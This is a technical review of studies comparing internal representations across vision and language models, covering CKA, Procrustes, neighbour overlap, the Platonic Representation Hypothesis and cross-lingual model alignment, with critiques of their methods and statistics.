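Radwan passed images through five vision models and joined their outputs into a single list of 5,888 numbers per image. For each domain, such as photographs, medical scans, satellite images or microscopy, Radwan used the 16 directions of greatest variance as a basis. To compare two domains, Radwan projected the same images onto both bases and computed CKA between the two sets of 16 coordinates, first with images from one domain and then with images from the other. Procrustes-CKA is the average of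 the two results. Its median was 0.679 across four domains and 0.604 across eight. Random 16-dimensional bases gave a median of 0.19, and a basis computed from raw pixels gave 0.263.

Each CKA calculation measures whether two bases extract similar information from the same set of images, so it doesn't compare the arrangement of scans with that of photographs. Two bases can extract similar information without sharing any directions. Suppose two of the five models each have a unit that responds to brightness in exactly the same way. If the photograph basis uses one unit and the scan basis uses the other, the directions are perpendicular, but every image has the same coordinate on both, so CKA is 1.

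Something like this seems to have happened. The median mean squared cosine between the domains' bases was only 0.042. This is about 15 times the chance level of 0.003 (16/5,888), but equivalent to less than one shared direction out of 16. The chance level would also be higher if the data occupied only part of the space. The joined outputs have an effective dimension of 60 to 300, depending on the domain, and two random 16-dimensional subspaces within the same 300 dimensions would score 0.053, which is more than the observed median. Radwan acknowledges that the domains share almost no exact directions, but describes their geometry as the same up to a rotation. Procrustes-CKA can't establish that either, for the reason above.

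The preprint also reports a direct Procrustes comparison of the bases, and the numbers can't be right. The calculation finds the best rotation R and reports ‖B_A − B_B R‖²/‖B_A‖². For bases with perpendicular columns of length 1, this equals

2 − 2 × (mean cosine of the principal angles).

None of these cosines is negative, so the result can't exceed 2, which it reaches when the subspaces are completely perpendicular. Radwan reports values from 1.92 to 2.04, with a median of 1.97.

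The formula for R probably explains the error. Radwan takes the singular value decomposition B_AᵀB_B = UΣVᵀ and sets R = UVᵀ, but with the matrices in that order, the best rotation of B_B onto B_A is the transpose, VUᵀ. Using UVᵀ instead generally leaves positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so the values fall close to 2, either above or below.

We can also check the reported values against the cosines. A mean squared cosine of 0.042 over 16 angles means that the squared cosines sum to 0.67. The cosines then sum to at least √0.67 = 0.82, if only one is above zero, and at most 3.28, if all are equal, so the correct Procrustes value for such a pair is between 1.59 and 1.90. About half the pairs have a mean squared cosine at least this high and should score 1.90 or less, but the lowest reported value is 1.92. Radwan prefers Procrustes-CKA partly because the Procrustes values were nearly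 the same for every pair of domains, but the error may have caused that similarity.

A smaller problem is that the text reports that all six pairs among the first four domains passed a threshold of 0.50 set in advance, but photographs and microscopy scored 0.430. Another is that the score rises with the number of directions, from 0.55 with four directions to 0.79 with 64. Some rise is inevitable, because two bases that each include every direction would score 1.

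The highest scores may reflect simple image properties. Among the first four domains, the three pairs without photographs scored 0.73 to 0.78, while the three pairs with photographs scored 0.43 to 0.63. The main direction correlated at 0.86 with edge density in satellite images and at 0.84 with spatial frequency, a measure of how fine the detail is, in medical scans. In photographs, its correlation with any such property was at most 0.07. CKA gives extra weight to the largest directions, so a shared response to edges and texture could account for much of the agreement among the other three domains.

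Even a sound result would provide little evidence about architecture, because the comparison across domains uses a single representation joined from all five models and doesn't compare one architecture with another. All five were also trained mainly on ordinary photographs. Leaving out any one model changed the median only to between 0.647 and 0.701, so no single model determines the score, but the models' individual geometries may still differ.

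Other experiments in the preprint compare models directly. On 13,394 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, 12 models trained with labels, captions or matching tasks had an average calibrated CKA of 0.865, while two models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images scored 0.116. When the comparison used the other image domains, the ratio between the two groups' scores fell from 7.4 to 1.22. The apparent effect of the training objective therefore depended greatly on the evaluation images, perhaps because ten easily recognised classes favour models that separate classes well.

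Radwan also grouped models into a tree by similarity and repeated this with seven sets of images. The correlation between trees averaged 0.916 and was never below 0.80. As in the study by Ciernik and colleagues, the pattern of similarity between models was fairly stable even though the scores changed.

### Unfamiliar images

A simpler way to test the effect of the evaluation inputs is to keep two networks fixed and show them increasingly unusual images. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) did this with pairs of convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The networks in each pair had the same architecture but different seeds. The paper compared them on ordinary ImageNet images and on 17 altered sets, including sketches, silhouettes, inverted colours and pictures with the texture of one object and the shape of another.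 Its Procrustes score was the correlation between the two networks' hidden states after the best rotation, averaged over five splits of the images into fitting and test sets.

Early layers matched about as well on the altered images as on ordinary ones, but later layers matched less well, especially on image sets that the networks classified less accurately. The seed therefore makes a bigger difference on unfamiliar inputs. A comparison of architectures on such inputs needs a seed baseline from the same images, because a baseline from ordinary photographs would exaggerate the differences between architectures.

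Sample size could explain some of the divergence. Later layers of these networks have more channels, and fitting a rotation well among more channels takes more images. If the altered sets were smaller than the ImageNet set, scores on held-out images would fall most in the later layers even if the geometry matched equally well. Similarity among the images may also partly explain the high scores in early layers, and the correction by Cui and colleagues would remove that effect.

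Kapoor and colleagues also found that most of the match appeared within the first pass through the training images, long before accuracy peaked. Trained networks had Procrustes scores that were on average 145% higher than those of untrained networks in the first half of the layers and 494% higher in the second half. The researchers conclude that image statistics and architecture drive the match more than the final solution to the task does.

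But in one pass through ImageNet, the networks train on more than a million labelled examples and learn a good deal about the task. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know when in that first pass the match appears. Networks trained without labels provide stronger evidence. They showed the same early rise, so labels aren't necessary for it, although those networks still had a training objective.

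Allowing any linear map instead of a rotation improved the match only slightly, so networks with different seeds mostly shared the same distances as well as the same linearly readable information. Architecture affected whether they also shared individual units. In the convolutional networks, matching units one to one worked worse after the researchers applied a random rotation to one network. For ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. In vision transformers, the rotation made no clear difference. The convolutional networks probably differ because they use ReLU, which ties features to particular units. Rotations don't change Procrustes or CKA scores, so neither measure would detect this effect of architecture.

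### Layer by layer in language models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared every layer of 24 released language models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with every layer of the others. They took the hidden state at the last token of each of 2,048 web texts and measured how much each text's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between layers. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.005.

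For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours. Many of these shared neighbours had little in common except that they ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six neighbours, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths matched better than other layers. A test that allowed for the similarity of adjacent layers gave a p-value of at most 0.005 for every pair.

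The result depended on the text, even though the networks stayed the same.

| Text | Which layers matched |
|---|---|
| Web pages and film reviews | Layers at similar relative depths |
| English books in one model, German translations in the other | Layers at similar depths, but weakly, with the best matches in the middle |
| Instructions, given to Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning | Early layers matched, late layers much less |
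| Random letters, numbers and punctuation | Early and late layers matched one another; middle layers matched poorly |

With random strings, the early and late layers grouped items by their last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" was close to others with the same ending. Agreement on such an obvious feature is weak evidence of shared processing. Comparing models on only one kind of input can also miss differences between them. On web text, the instruction-tuned model looked very similar to the original at every depth, and the effect of the extra training was visible only on the kind of input it had targeted.

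Despite the paper's title, 23 of the 24 models are transformers, and several are versions of the same model. The other is Falcon Mamba, a state-space model. The study therefore supports the claim that different transformers develop similar sequences of neighbourhoods more strongly than the claim that architecture has no effect.

Radwan also compared six language models from five families, using the 200 largest principal components of a middle layer. On film-review sentences, the median calibrated CKA was 0.907. On Wikipedia sentences, it was 0.907 a quarter of the way through the models and 0.886 three quarters of the way through. Changing the text made little difference, though the layers also changed.

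Four BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words, had a median score of 0.815 with one another but only 0.390 with models that predict the next word. The different training objectives may explain the gap, but BERT-type models also read text in both directions and learned from different data. Trained models scored only 0.041 with untrained ones, which shows that training changes the geometry. Radwan also concludes from this score that architecture is not the source of the similarity, but measuring how much architecture contributes requires comparing untrained models with one another, as *Convergence Without Understanding* did.

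Separately trained language models also develop similar representations early in training. Kapoor and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-160M, a small transformer, trained from different seeds. The Procrustes match between copies peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the training run, then levelled off or fell slightly while next-word prediction kept improving. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found similarly early agreement between Pythia and Mamba.

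### Family, release date and architecture

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey of language-model designs. Its current version covers 43 models from ten families, of which seven are transformers, two are state-space models and one, RWKV-7, is recurrent. It compares the models' geometries indirectly, by testing which grammatical and lexical features best predict the distances between sentences in each model.

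They used about 7,700 artificial sentences described by 12 features, such as relative clause type or word frequency. For each layer, they fitted a formula that predicts the distance between two sentences from their differences on these features. They then scrambled one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction worsened. The resulting 12 feature importances and their interactions make up the layer's "linguistic signature". To compare models with different numbers of layers, they stretched or compressed the sequences of signatures to match as closely as possible.

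Release date was the best predictor of how similar two models' signatures were, followed by family. The number of parameters, amount of training text and number of layers mattered less, and architecture class added little.

The weak result for architecture is less informative than it seems, because every model in a family has the same class of architecture, so family determines class. For recurrent networks the two are identical, since RWKV-7 is the only recurrent family in the survey. Once the analysis includes family, architecture class can explain almost nothing more, even if it has a large effect. Family also covers tokenizer, training data and training procedure. Jalouzot and colleagues describe release date as a stand-in for changes across the industry from year to year, including changes in architectural details.

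Signatures also leave out much of the geometry. The correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers but only about 0.2 in the first and last layers. Two models with the same signature could still differ in ways that the 12 features don't capture.

One example from the survey suggests that training data may matter more than architecture. Among layers at similar depths in other model families, the closest match to layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, was a layer of Mamba-790M, a state-space model with about an eighth as many parameters. The worst match was a layer of Qwen3-4B, a transformer closer to Pythia in size. Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer and training text, while Qwen3 is much newer and was trained on different text. However, the example was chosen to illustrate the survey's method, and Qwen3's new tokenizer or training procedure could also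 explain the result.

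## Whether more capable models become more alike

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models with different designs and training data become more alike as they improve. If they are right, neither architecture nor any single dataset can fully explain the models' common geometry. In 2026 several groups re-examined the paper's evidence and reached conflicting conclusions.

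### The Platonic hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and Huh and colleagues expect good enough networks to recover the same structure from either.

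"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. It grouped the models by their performance on new tasks, then measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap within each group. The strongest models largely agreed on which images were similar, while the weak ones varied more. But the 78 models ranged from untrained networks to CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. If most models in the strongest group were trained in similar ways, that could also explain why they were alike.

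The better-known test gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, the researchers measured the overlap between the ten pictures nearest to the picture in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in the language model. They did this for every combination of layers from the two models and kept the highest score.

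Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. Even so, the overlap reached only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.01 for random pairing. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

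They propose three causes of convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more varied data and tasks leaves less choice.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it, whatever their architecture.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

All three causes would increase similarity with scale, so a rising trend isn't evidence for one over the others. Controlled experiments are better at distinguishing them, and Park's comparison of one-task and two-task transformers gives some support to the first cause.

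To check their theoretical argument about co-occurrence, Huh and colleagues counted which colours appear near one another in photographs. The resulting arrangement resembled both how language models arrange colours after learning from text and how people perceive them. Colour is a favourable case because colour words correspond closely to something visible, whereas a sentence about freedom of speech does not. The researchers accept that information missing from one kind of data limits how similar two models can become. They also suggest that models converge partly because AI developers share goals and hardware and so tend to build similar systems.

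### Shared neighbours without shared distances

The original trend depended on the choice of measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the link between performance and similarity as appearing only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a weak trend with CKA.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, repeated the picture-and-caption test with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). The study calibrated each pair's highest score across layers against randomly paired inputs. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' capability before and after calibration.

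| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not by how much, so the uncalibrated correlation of 0.86 for CKA is compatible with the earlier report of a weak trend. A correlation of 0.45 still indicates some trend, but much of the apparent convergence in CKA and Procrustes seems to come from the higher chance scores of wider and deeper models.

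The researchers also tried CKA with a narrow kernel, which depends mostly on the distances between close neighbours, and found no similarity after calibration. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, a weaker claim than the Platonic one.

A test with videos and their descriptions gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability. Neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller video models seemed to limit the overlap, however capable the language model was.

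### The problem with calibrating the best layer

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that calibration may itself have removed the trend in CKA. When the score is a maximum over layers, the threshold is close to the highest chance score of any layer pair. That chance score comes from the layers with the highest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that match best.

Suppose a small model's best layer has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model, and a large model's best layer has 0.55. If both layers have a threshold of 0.10, calibrating them alone gives 0.44 for the small model and 0.50 for the large one. But suppose some other layer raises the threshold for the maximum CKA across layers to 0.20 in the small model and 0.35 in the large one. The calibrated scores are then 0.38 and 0.31, so the large model appears less similar to the vision model than the small one does.

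Shi and colleagues found this pattern in some families of language models but not others. The table shows the correlation between model size and CKA with the vision models, using the best layer pair.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
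| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia after calibration because CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size, while the threshold rose by only 0.0063. In the other three families, the highest chance score grew at least as fast as CKA. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families.

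The maximum with calibration is a valid test of whether two models have any layers that match better than chance, but it is less suitable for comparing how similar different pairs of models are, which is necessary to support a claim about convergence. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem. For LLaMA-1, that method gave a trend of −0.88, although the researchers had expected it to preserve the trend. Debiased CKA, whose chance score averages zero, was much more stable, and calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in any family.

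None of this establishes that distances converge. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, and three models would fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. Size, width and depth also increase together in these families.

They also found that the trends in the BLOOMZ family depend on how the hidden states are prepared. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before scaling each hidden state to the same length. With that preparation, and after subtracting the average chance score, the trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With scaling alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. A few very large coordinates probably dominate the unclipped states, much as a single direction dominated the transformers studied by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz. Clipping may well be the better choice, but without it even the trend in neighbour overlap, which both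 sides had treated as secure, reverses in this family.

### More pictures, finer distinctions

In a small collection, two models can pick the same nearest neighbour because there is no better match. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the models can pick different but sensible neighbours. A vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model can find a caption about the same model of car.

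Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement holds in larger collections. They kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pairs, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

| Pairs searched | Overlap, nearest neighbour only | Overlap, ten nearest | Chance, ten nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
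| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

The overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level, whereas the overlap of 0.135 is only 14 times that level. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would share all ten neighbours in a collection of any size, so a high ratio to chance isn't evidence of convergence. Most of the matches they inspected in the larger collections were near-duplicates, such as two slightly different crops of one picture, so even the small remaining overlap overstates how much fine detail the two models share.

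Pairs of models that process the same kind of input had much higher overlaps, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection does not by itself eliminate agreement. These pairs included two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which share a design and training data, as well as DINOv2 and CLIP's vision model, which were trained in quite different ways.

The overlap between pictures and captions stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection's size, or 150,000 neighbours for 15 million pairs. The original test also used about 1% (ten neighbours out of 1,024), so it measured agreement on fairly broad groupings. In a collection of a million pairs, stronger language models no longer matched the vision model better than weaker ones did on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 10,000.

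Shi and colleagues argue that the collapse comes at least partly from this change of scale. They enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384 and kept the number of neighbours at ten. The typical rates of decline they found imply the following changes.

| Models compared | Share of the original overlap left |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 96% |
| Two different vision models | 42% |
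| A vision model and a language model | 9% |
| Randomly paired inputs | 1.6% |

The change of scale was the same in every row, but the losses differed greatly. Models that share an architecture and training data agree even on small distinctions. Different vision models agree on them less, and vision models hardly agree on them with language models. This supports the main conclusion of Koepke and colleagues, although a single overlap score can't be compared between collections of different sizes.

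They also checked whether the original trend continued in newer language models, and on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning it didn't. The line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than the newer models' average did, with R² between −1.75 and −0.58. Leaving out models with extra training for conversation or reasoning didn't restore the trend, and neither did using larger versions of DINOv2. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction (R² of 0.49) or by choosing plausible endings to everyday scenes (0.30). Perhaps overlap with vision models follows skill at predicting ordinary text more closely than skill at reasoning.

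### Is the disagreement only about detail?

Short captions may cause some of the disagreement, since Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions improved the match between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues used Gemini, an AI model, to write descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They found that the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The table compares the similarity between vision and language models with the similarity between different vision models. RSA measures similarity by correlating one model's distances between inputs with the other's.

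| Measure | Vision–language similarity as a share of vision–vision similarity |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, photographs in the same class | 77–85% |
| RSA, class averages | 84% or less |

Vision and language models are most similar along the largest directions of variation, which dominate CKA. RSA between them was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three largest directions, but fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Similarity between vision models didn't fall in this way, so the smaller directions aren't just noise. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but differ in the details.

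Their class results don't fully fit this conclusion. If the models differed only in detail, agreement within classes should be much further below the vision models' level than agreement between class averages, but both are about equally close to it. Agreement is low on the order of all the distances taken together. The models may therefore also differ in how large the distances within a class are relative to those between classes, which would be a difference in overall geometry as well as in detail.

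Some of the fall in overlap comes from the measure itself. When the researchers added several generated captions for each picture, or several pictures for each caption, overlap fell because the extra items replaced the original neighbours in only one of the models. They treat this drop as the result of a flaw in the method, not as evidence that the models differ.

### Links that span the whole set

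Neighbour overlap compares only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA compares all inputs and takes distances into account. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences by seeking a measure that covers all inputs but ignores exact distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, one adds links from shortest to longest, skipping any link between two inputs that are already connected. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 of the 523,776 possible links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. With random pairing, two trees would share about two links.

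All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and after calibration, the overlap generally rose with capability. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

Shi and colleagues point out that these trees capture less global structure than they appear to. A minimum spanning tree must include the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link from the same input with that one would shorten the tree. Nearest-neighbour links therefore make up at least half of any such tree. In these models, they made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two models shared. Unsurprisingly, tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

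The other links, which join separate clusters, are a better test of global structure. At the two depths tested, 93% and 100% of model pairs shared more of these links than chance would predict, so there is some shared structure beyond nearest neighbours. Whether it grows with capability is unproven, because there was no clear evidence that larger models shared more of the links. In BLOOMZ, the correlation with size was 0.57 (p = 0.23).

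You et al. also tested distances by weighting each shared link by how closely the two models agree on its length. They put both models on a common scale and used the weight exp(−|log r|/τ), where r is the ratio of the two lengths and a larger τ tolerates more disagreement. The table shows how much of each calibrated score remained and the weight of a link whose length differs by 10% between the models.

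| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap left | Tree overlap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, but the rise with capability also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. The same happened with videos and text. This supports the view that models are more alike in their relations than in their distances. However, at τ = 0.01, a difference of only 5% reduces a link's weight to less than 0.01, and even two copies of one model trained from different seeds might fail such a strict test. The middle row suggests that the lengths of shared links often differ by about 10%, which would still be a partial match.

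### Shared reality or shared training data

The best-supported result in this dispute is that vision and language models agree on broad groupings far more than would be expected by chance. Earlier language models that predicted text better also tended to agree more with vision models in this way, at least when the hidden states were prepared as they were originally, but neither result identifies a cause.

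All 12 language models and all 17 vision models in the main comparison's 204 pairs are transformers, so it can't show that models with different architectures converge. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models that read text from left to right had higher CKA with one another than with FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions. Neighbour overlap didn't separate the two types of architecture, however. The models also differed in training objective and data, and four models are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of architecture.

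Comparisons among language models provide little evidence on whether convergence needs shared data, because most large language models learn from overlapping web text. Shi and colleagues prove that when two runs use the same training conditions, sharing a training corpus can't lower their expected CKA or neighbour overlap. It can raise both, so models trained on a common corpus may be more similar than they would be if trained on separate ones.

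Pairs of vision and language models provide better evidence, because shared training examples can't easily explain agreement between them. DINOv2, for example, learned from images without captions and OpenLLaMA learned from text, so they had no training examples in common. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that, across 44 vision and language encoders, the directions from one input to another match even where the positions of the inputs do not.

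But the image and text training data still have a common source. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they often publish the text and the picture on the same web page. Koepke and colleagues would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. The test material comes from Wikipedia, which language models usually train on, so some of them may have trained on the captions. Agreement between models could therefore reflect either the structure of the world or the part of it that people choose to put online.

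CLIP shows that training can change similarity separately from general ability. It matched language models better than other vision models did, presumably because it had learned from captions. The match weakened after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports that 14 language models were more alike on questions most of them got wrong than on questions most of them got right. Average CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four models answered correctly and 0.830 on questions that at least ten did. If competence itself made models more alike, they should be most alike on the problems they can solve. Two much larger models showed a similar gap. In mathematics the order was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones.

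The number of questions in each group may explain part of this pattern, because CKA tends to be higher when there are fewer inputs. Each of the four tests supplied 200 questions. If most of the science questions were easy and most of the mathematics problems were hard, the smaller group in each subject would have the higher score. Computing debiased CKA on groups of equal size would settle whether the number of questions contributes to the pattern.

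Larger models may become more alike because they train on the same text or because their texts describe the same world. To separate these explanations, researchers could train models of several sizes on collections of text that have no websites or authors in common. Including both state-space models and transformers would also test the effect of architecture. The researchers would need to compare the models at layers chosen in advance, on material from none of the collections, and with the number of neighbours fixed as a share of the evaluation set. Using artificial languages, Doshi and colleagues have already found similar neighbourhoods in models that shared no training sentences. If similarity also rose with size in models trained on separate collections of real text, shared training examples could not be the cause.

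## Maps fitted between separately trained models

Even when two language models have a high CKA, we don't know which hidden state in one corresponds to a given hidden state in the other, or whether the second model could use a state mapped from the first. To find out, researchers fit a map from one model's hidden states to the other's on some inputs, then check its predictions on new ones. In a harder test, called activation patching, they insert the mapped state into the second model as it runs and record how its output changes.

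Model stitching joins the front layers of one network to the back layers of another through a fitted layer, and the result depends heavily on how researchers fit that layer. One method is to train it to make the combined network give the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that this can produce hidden states quite unlike those the second network normally has, and can even make a layer look more similar to other layers than to itself. If the front layers already separate cats from dogs, for example, the fitted layer only has to pass on that distinction in any form that makes the back layers give the right answer.

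The alternative is to fit the layer to the second network's own hidden states. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this is too strict because it ignores which directions later layers use, and proposes matching the later layers' hidden states instead. Recent studies of language models mostly fit their maps to hidden states, so if a map works once inserted, that can't be because it was trained on the answers.

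### Word vectors in two languages

Researchers were fitting maps between separately trained models before today's language models existed. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) used word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which each word appears. The vectors for the English words "one" to "five" were arranged much like those for their Spanish counterparts, so a rotation and a change of scale might map one language's vectors onto the other's. To translate a new word, the method applies a linear map fitted on known translations and picks the word with the nearest vector in the other language.

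The method worked badly for many pairs of languages, and researchers mostly blamed differences between the languages. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) tested whether a shortage of training text in some languages could also explain the poor results. They trained every set of vectors by the same method and cut the Spanish Wikipedia down to the size of smaller ones. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, in which a correct translation counts 1 if it is the nearest word, 1/2 if second nearest, and so on.

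| Training text for the language paired with English | Spanish | Basque | Spanish, small dictionary | Quechua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedia | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.572 | 0.066 |
| Random sample, equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.037 | 0.054 |
| Matched topics, equal size | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.081 | 0.060 |
| Matched topics, word endings removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.052 | 0.041 |

Spanish was as hard to align with English as Quechua was when both had about 400,000 words of text. The gap between Basque and Spanish also shrank, from 0.291 to 0.129, but about 70% of that reduction came from the last step, which lowered the Spanish score far more than the Basque score. A lower Spanish score doesn't explain why Basque was hard to align, so differences between the languages may matter more for Basque than the smaller gap suggests.

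In the clearest control, Vulić and colleagues used only English, mapping vectors trained on little text onto vectors trained on the full Wikipedia. The map matched every frequent word to itself only once the smaller collection reached a million sentences, and infrequent words required five million. The language and training method were the same, so scarce data was enough to make the geometries differ. The geometries also continued to grow more similar after translation accuracy had levelled off.

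### Language models trained on separate languages

Language models give a word a different hidden state in each context, so a map between two models has many more states to match. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studied Goldfish, a family of small transformers each trained on a single language. The nine main models have the same design, with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, but separate vocabularies and training texts. Each learned from roughly 1,000 megabytes of text, adjusted for how much information a megabyte carries in its language.

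The researchers gave each pair of models translations of the same sentences and represented each sentence by an average of its tokens' hidden states, with more weight on later tokens. Across the 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they paired the sentences at random. For individual words, it was 0.38 when they matched words with their translations and 0.03 when they paired them at random, so the models' representations of whole sentences were more similar than their representations of individual words.

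The gap between matched and shuffled scores can't be explained by the chance similarity that any two point clouds of these shapes would have. Zhou and colleagues argue that it can't come from the shared architecture either, but the architecture is the same in both conditions, so shuffling doesn't test this. Shuffling tests whether the models respond similarly to a sentence and its translation. Part of the gap could come from similarities in length, numbers and names between the two sentences, which any two transformers might represent in much the same way. Testing untrained Goldfish models would show how large that part is.

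Training adds to the similarity. CKA rose with each increase in training text, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes, although the models also grew from 39 to 125 million parameters between 10 and 100 megabytes. Models of related languages were more alike, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. CKA had a correlation of −0.64 with a measure of grammatical distance. Models that predicted their own language better also tended to be more alike, though this link was weaker.

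Leakage of one language into another's training text probably explains little of this. In a sample of lines from the nine Goldfish collections, at most 0.1% of the lines in each of the eight non-English collections were English.

Comparing models from different research groups is a better test of architecture's effect. Zhou and colleagues compared five such models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives their CKA on matched sentences.

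| | English (Pythia) | Chinese (Zh-Pythia) | Portuguese (Tucano) | Polish (Bielik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Zh-Pythia) | 0.70 | | | |
| Portuguese (Tucano) | 0.84 | 0.69 | | |
| Polish (Bielik) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 | |
| Italian (Minerva) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The average is 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences. The English and Chinese models have the same design, width and depth, but the Chinese model is no closer to the English one than to the Italian one, which differs in design and depth. The English and Portuguese models score 0.84 despite their different designs. In this small sample, the languages seem to matter more than the details of the architecture. However, all five models are transformers. The check for foreign text also covered only the Goldfish collections, so the larger models may have seen more of one another's languages.

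An English Goldfish model and Pythia-160M have the same width and number of layers, and both learned English, but the CKA between them dropped in the middle layers. There was no such drop between Goldfish models trained on different languages. The training recipe or finer details of the design must therefore affect those layers, unless a few directions with very large values in Pythia's hidden states lowered the score.

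### What a rotation recovers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a rotation alone can connect the Goldfish models, using about 5,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages. They fitted the map on four fifths of the sentence pairs and tested it on the rest. For each test sentence, they found the nearest hidden state in the other model and checked whether it belonged to the translation. The table gives averages at the last layer.

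| Map | Translation found | Mean squared error | CKA after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Rotation or reflection | 88.7% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Any linear map, plus a shift | 81.4% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 | 0.760 |

Guessing among about 1,000 candidates would find the translation 0.1% of the time, so the unmapped states are practically useless for retrieval. Applying a rotation raises retrieval accuracy to 88.7%, even though a rotation can't change CKA.

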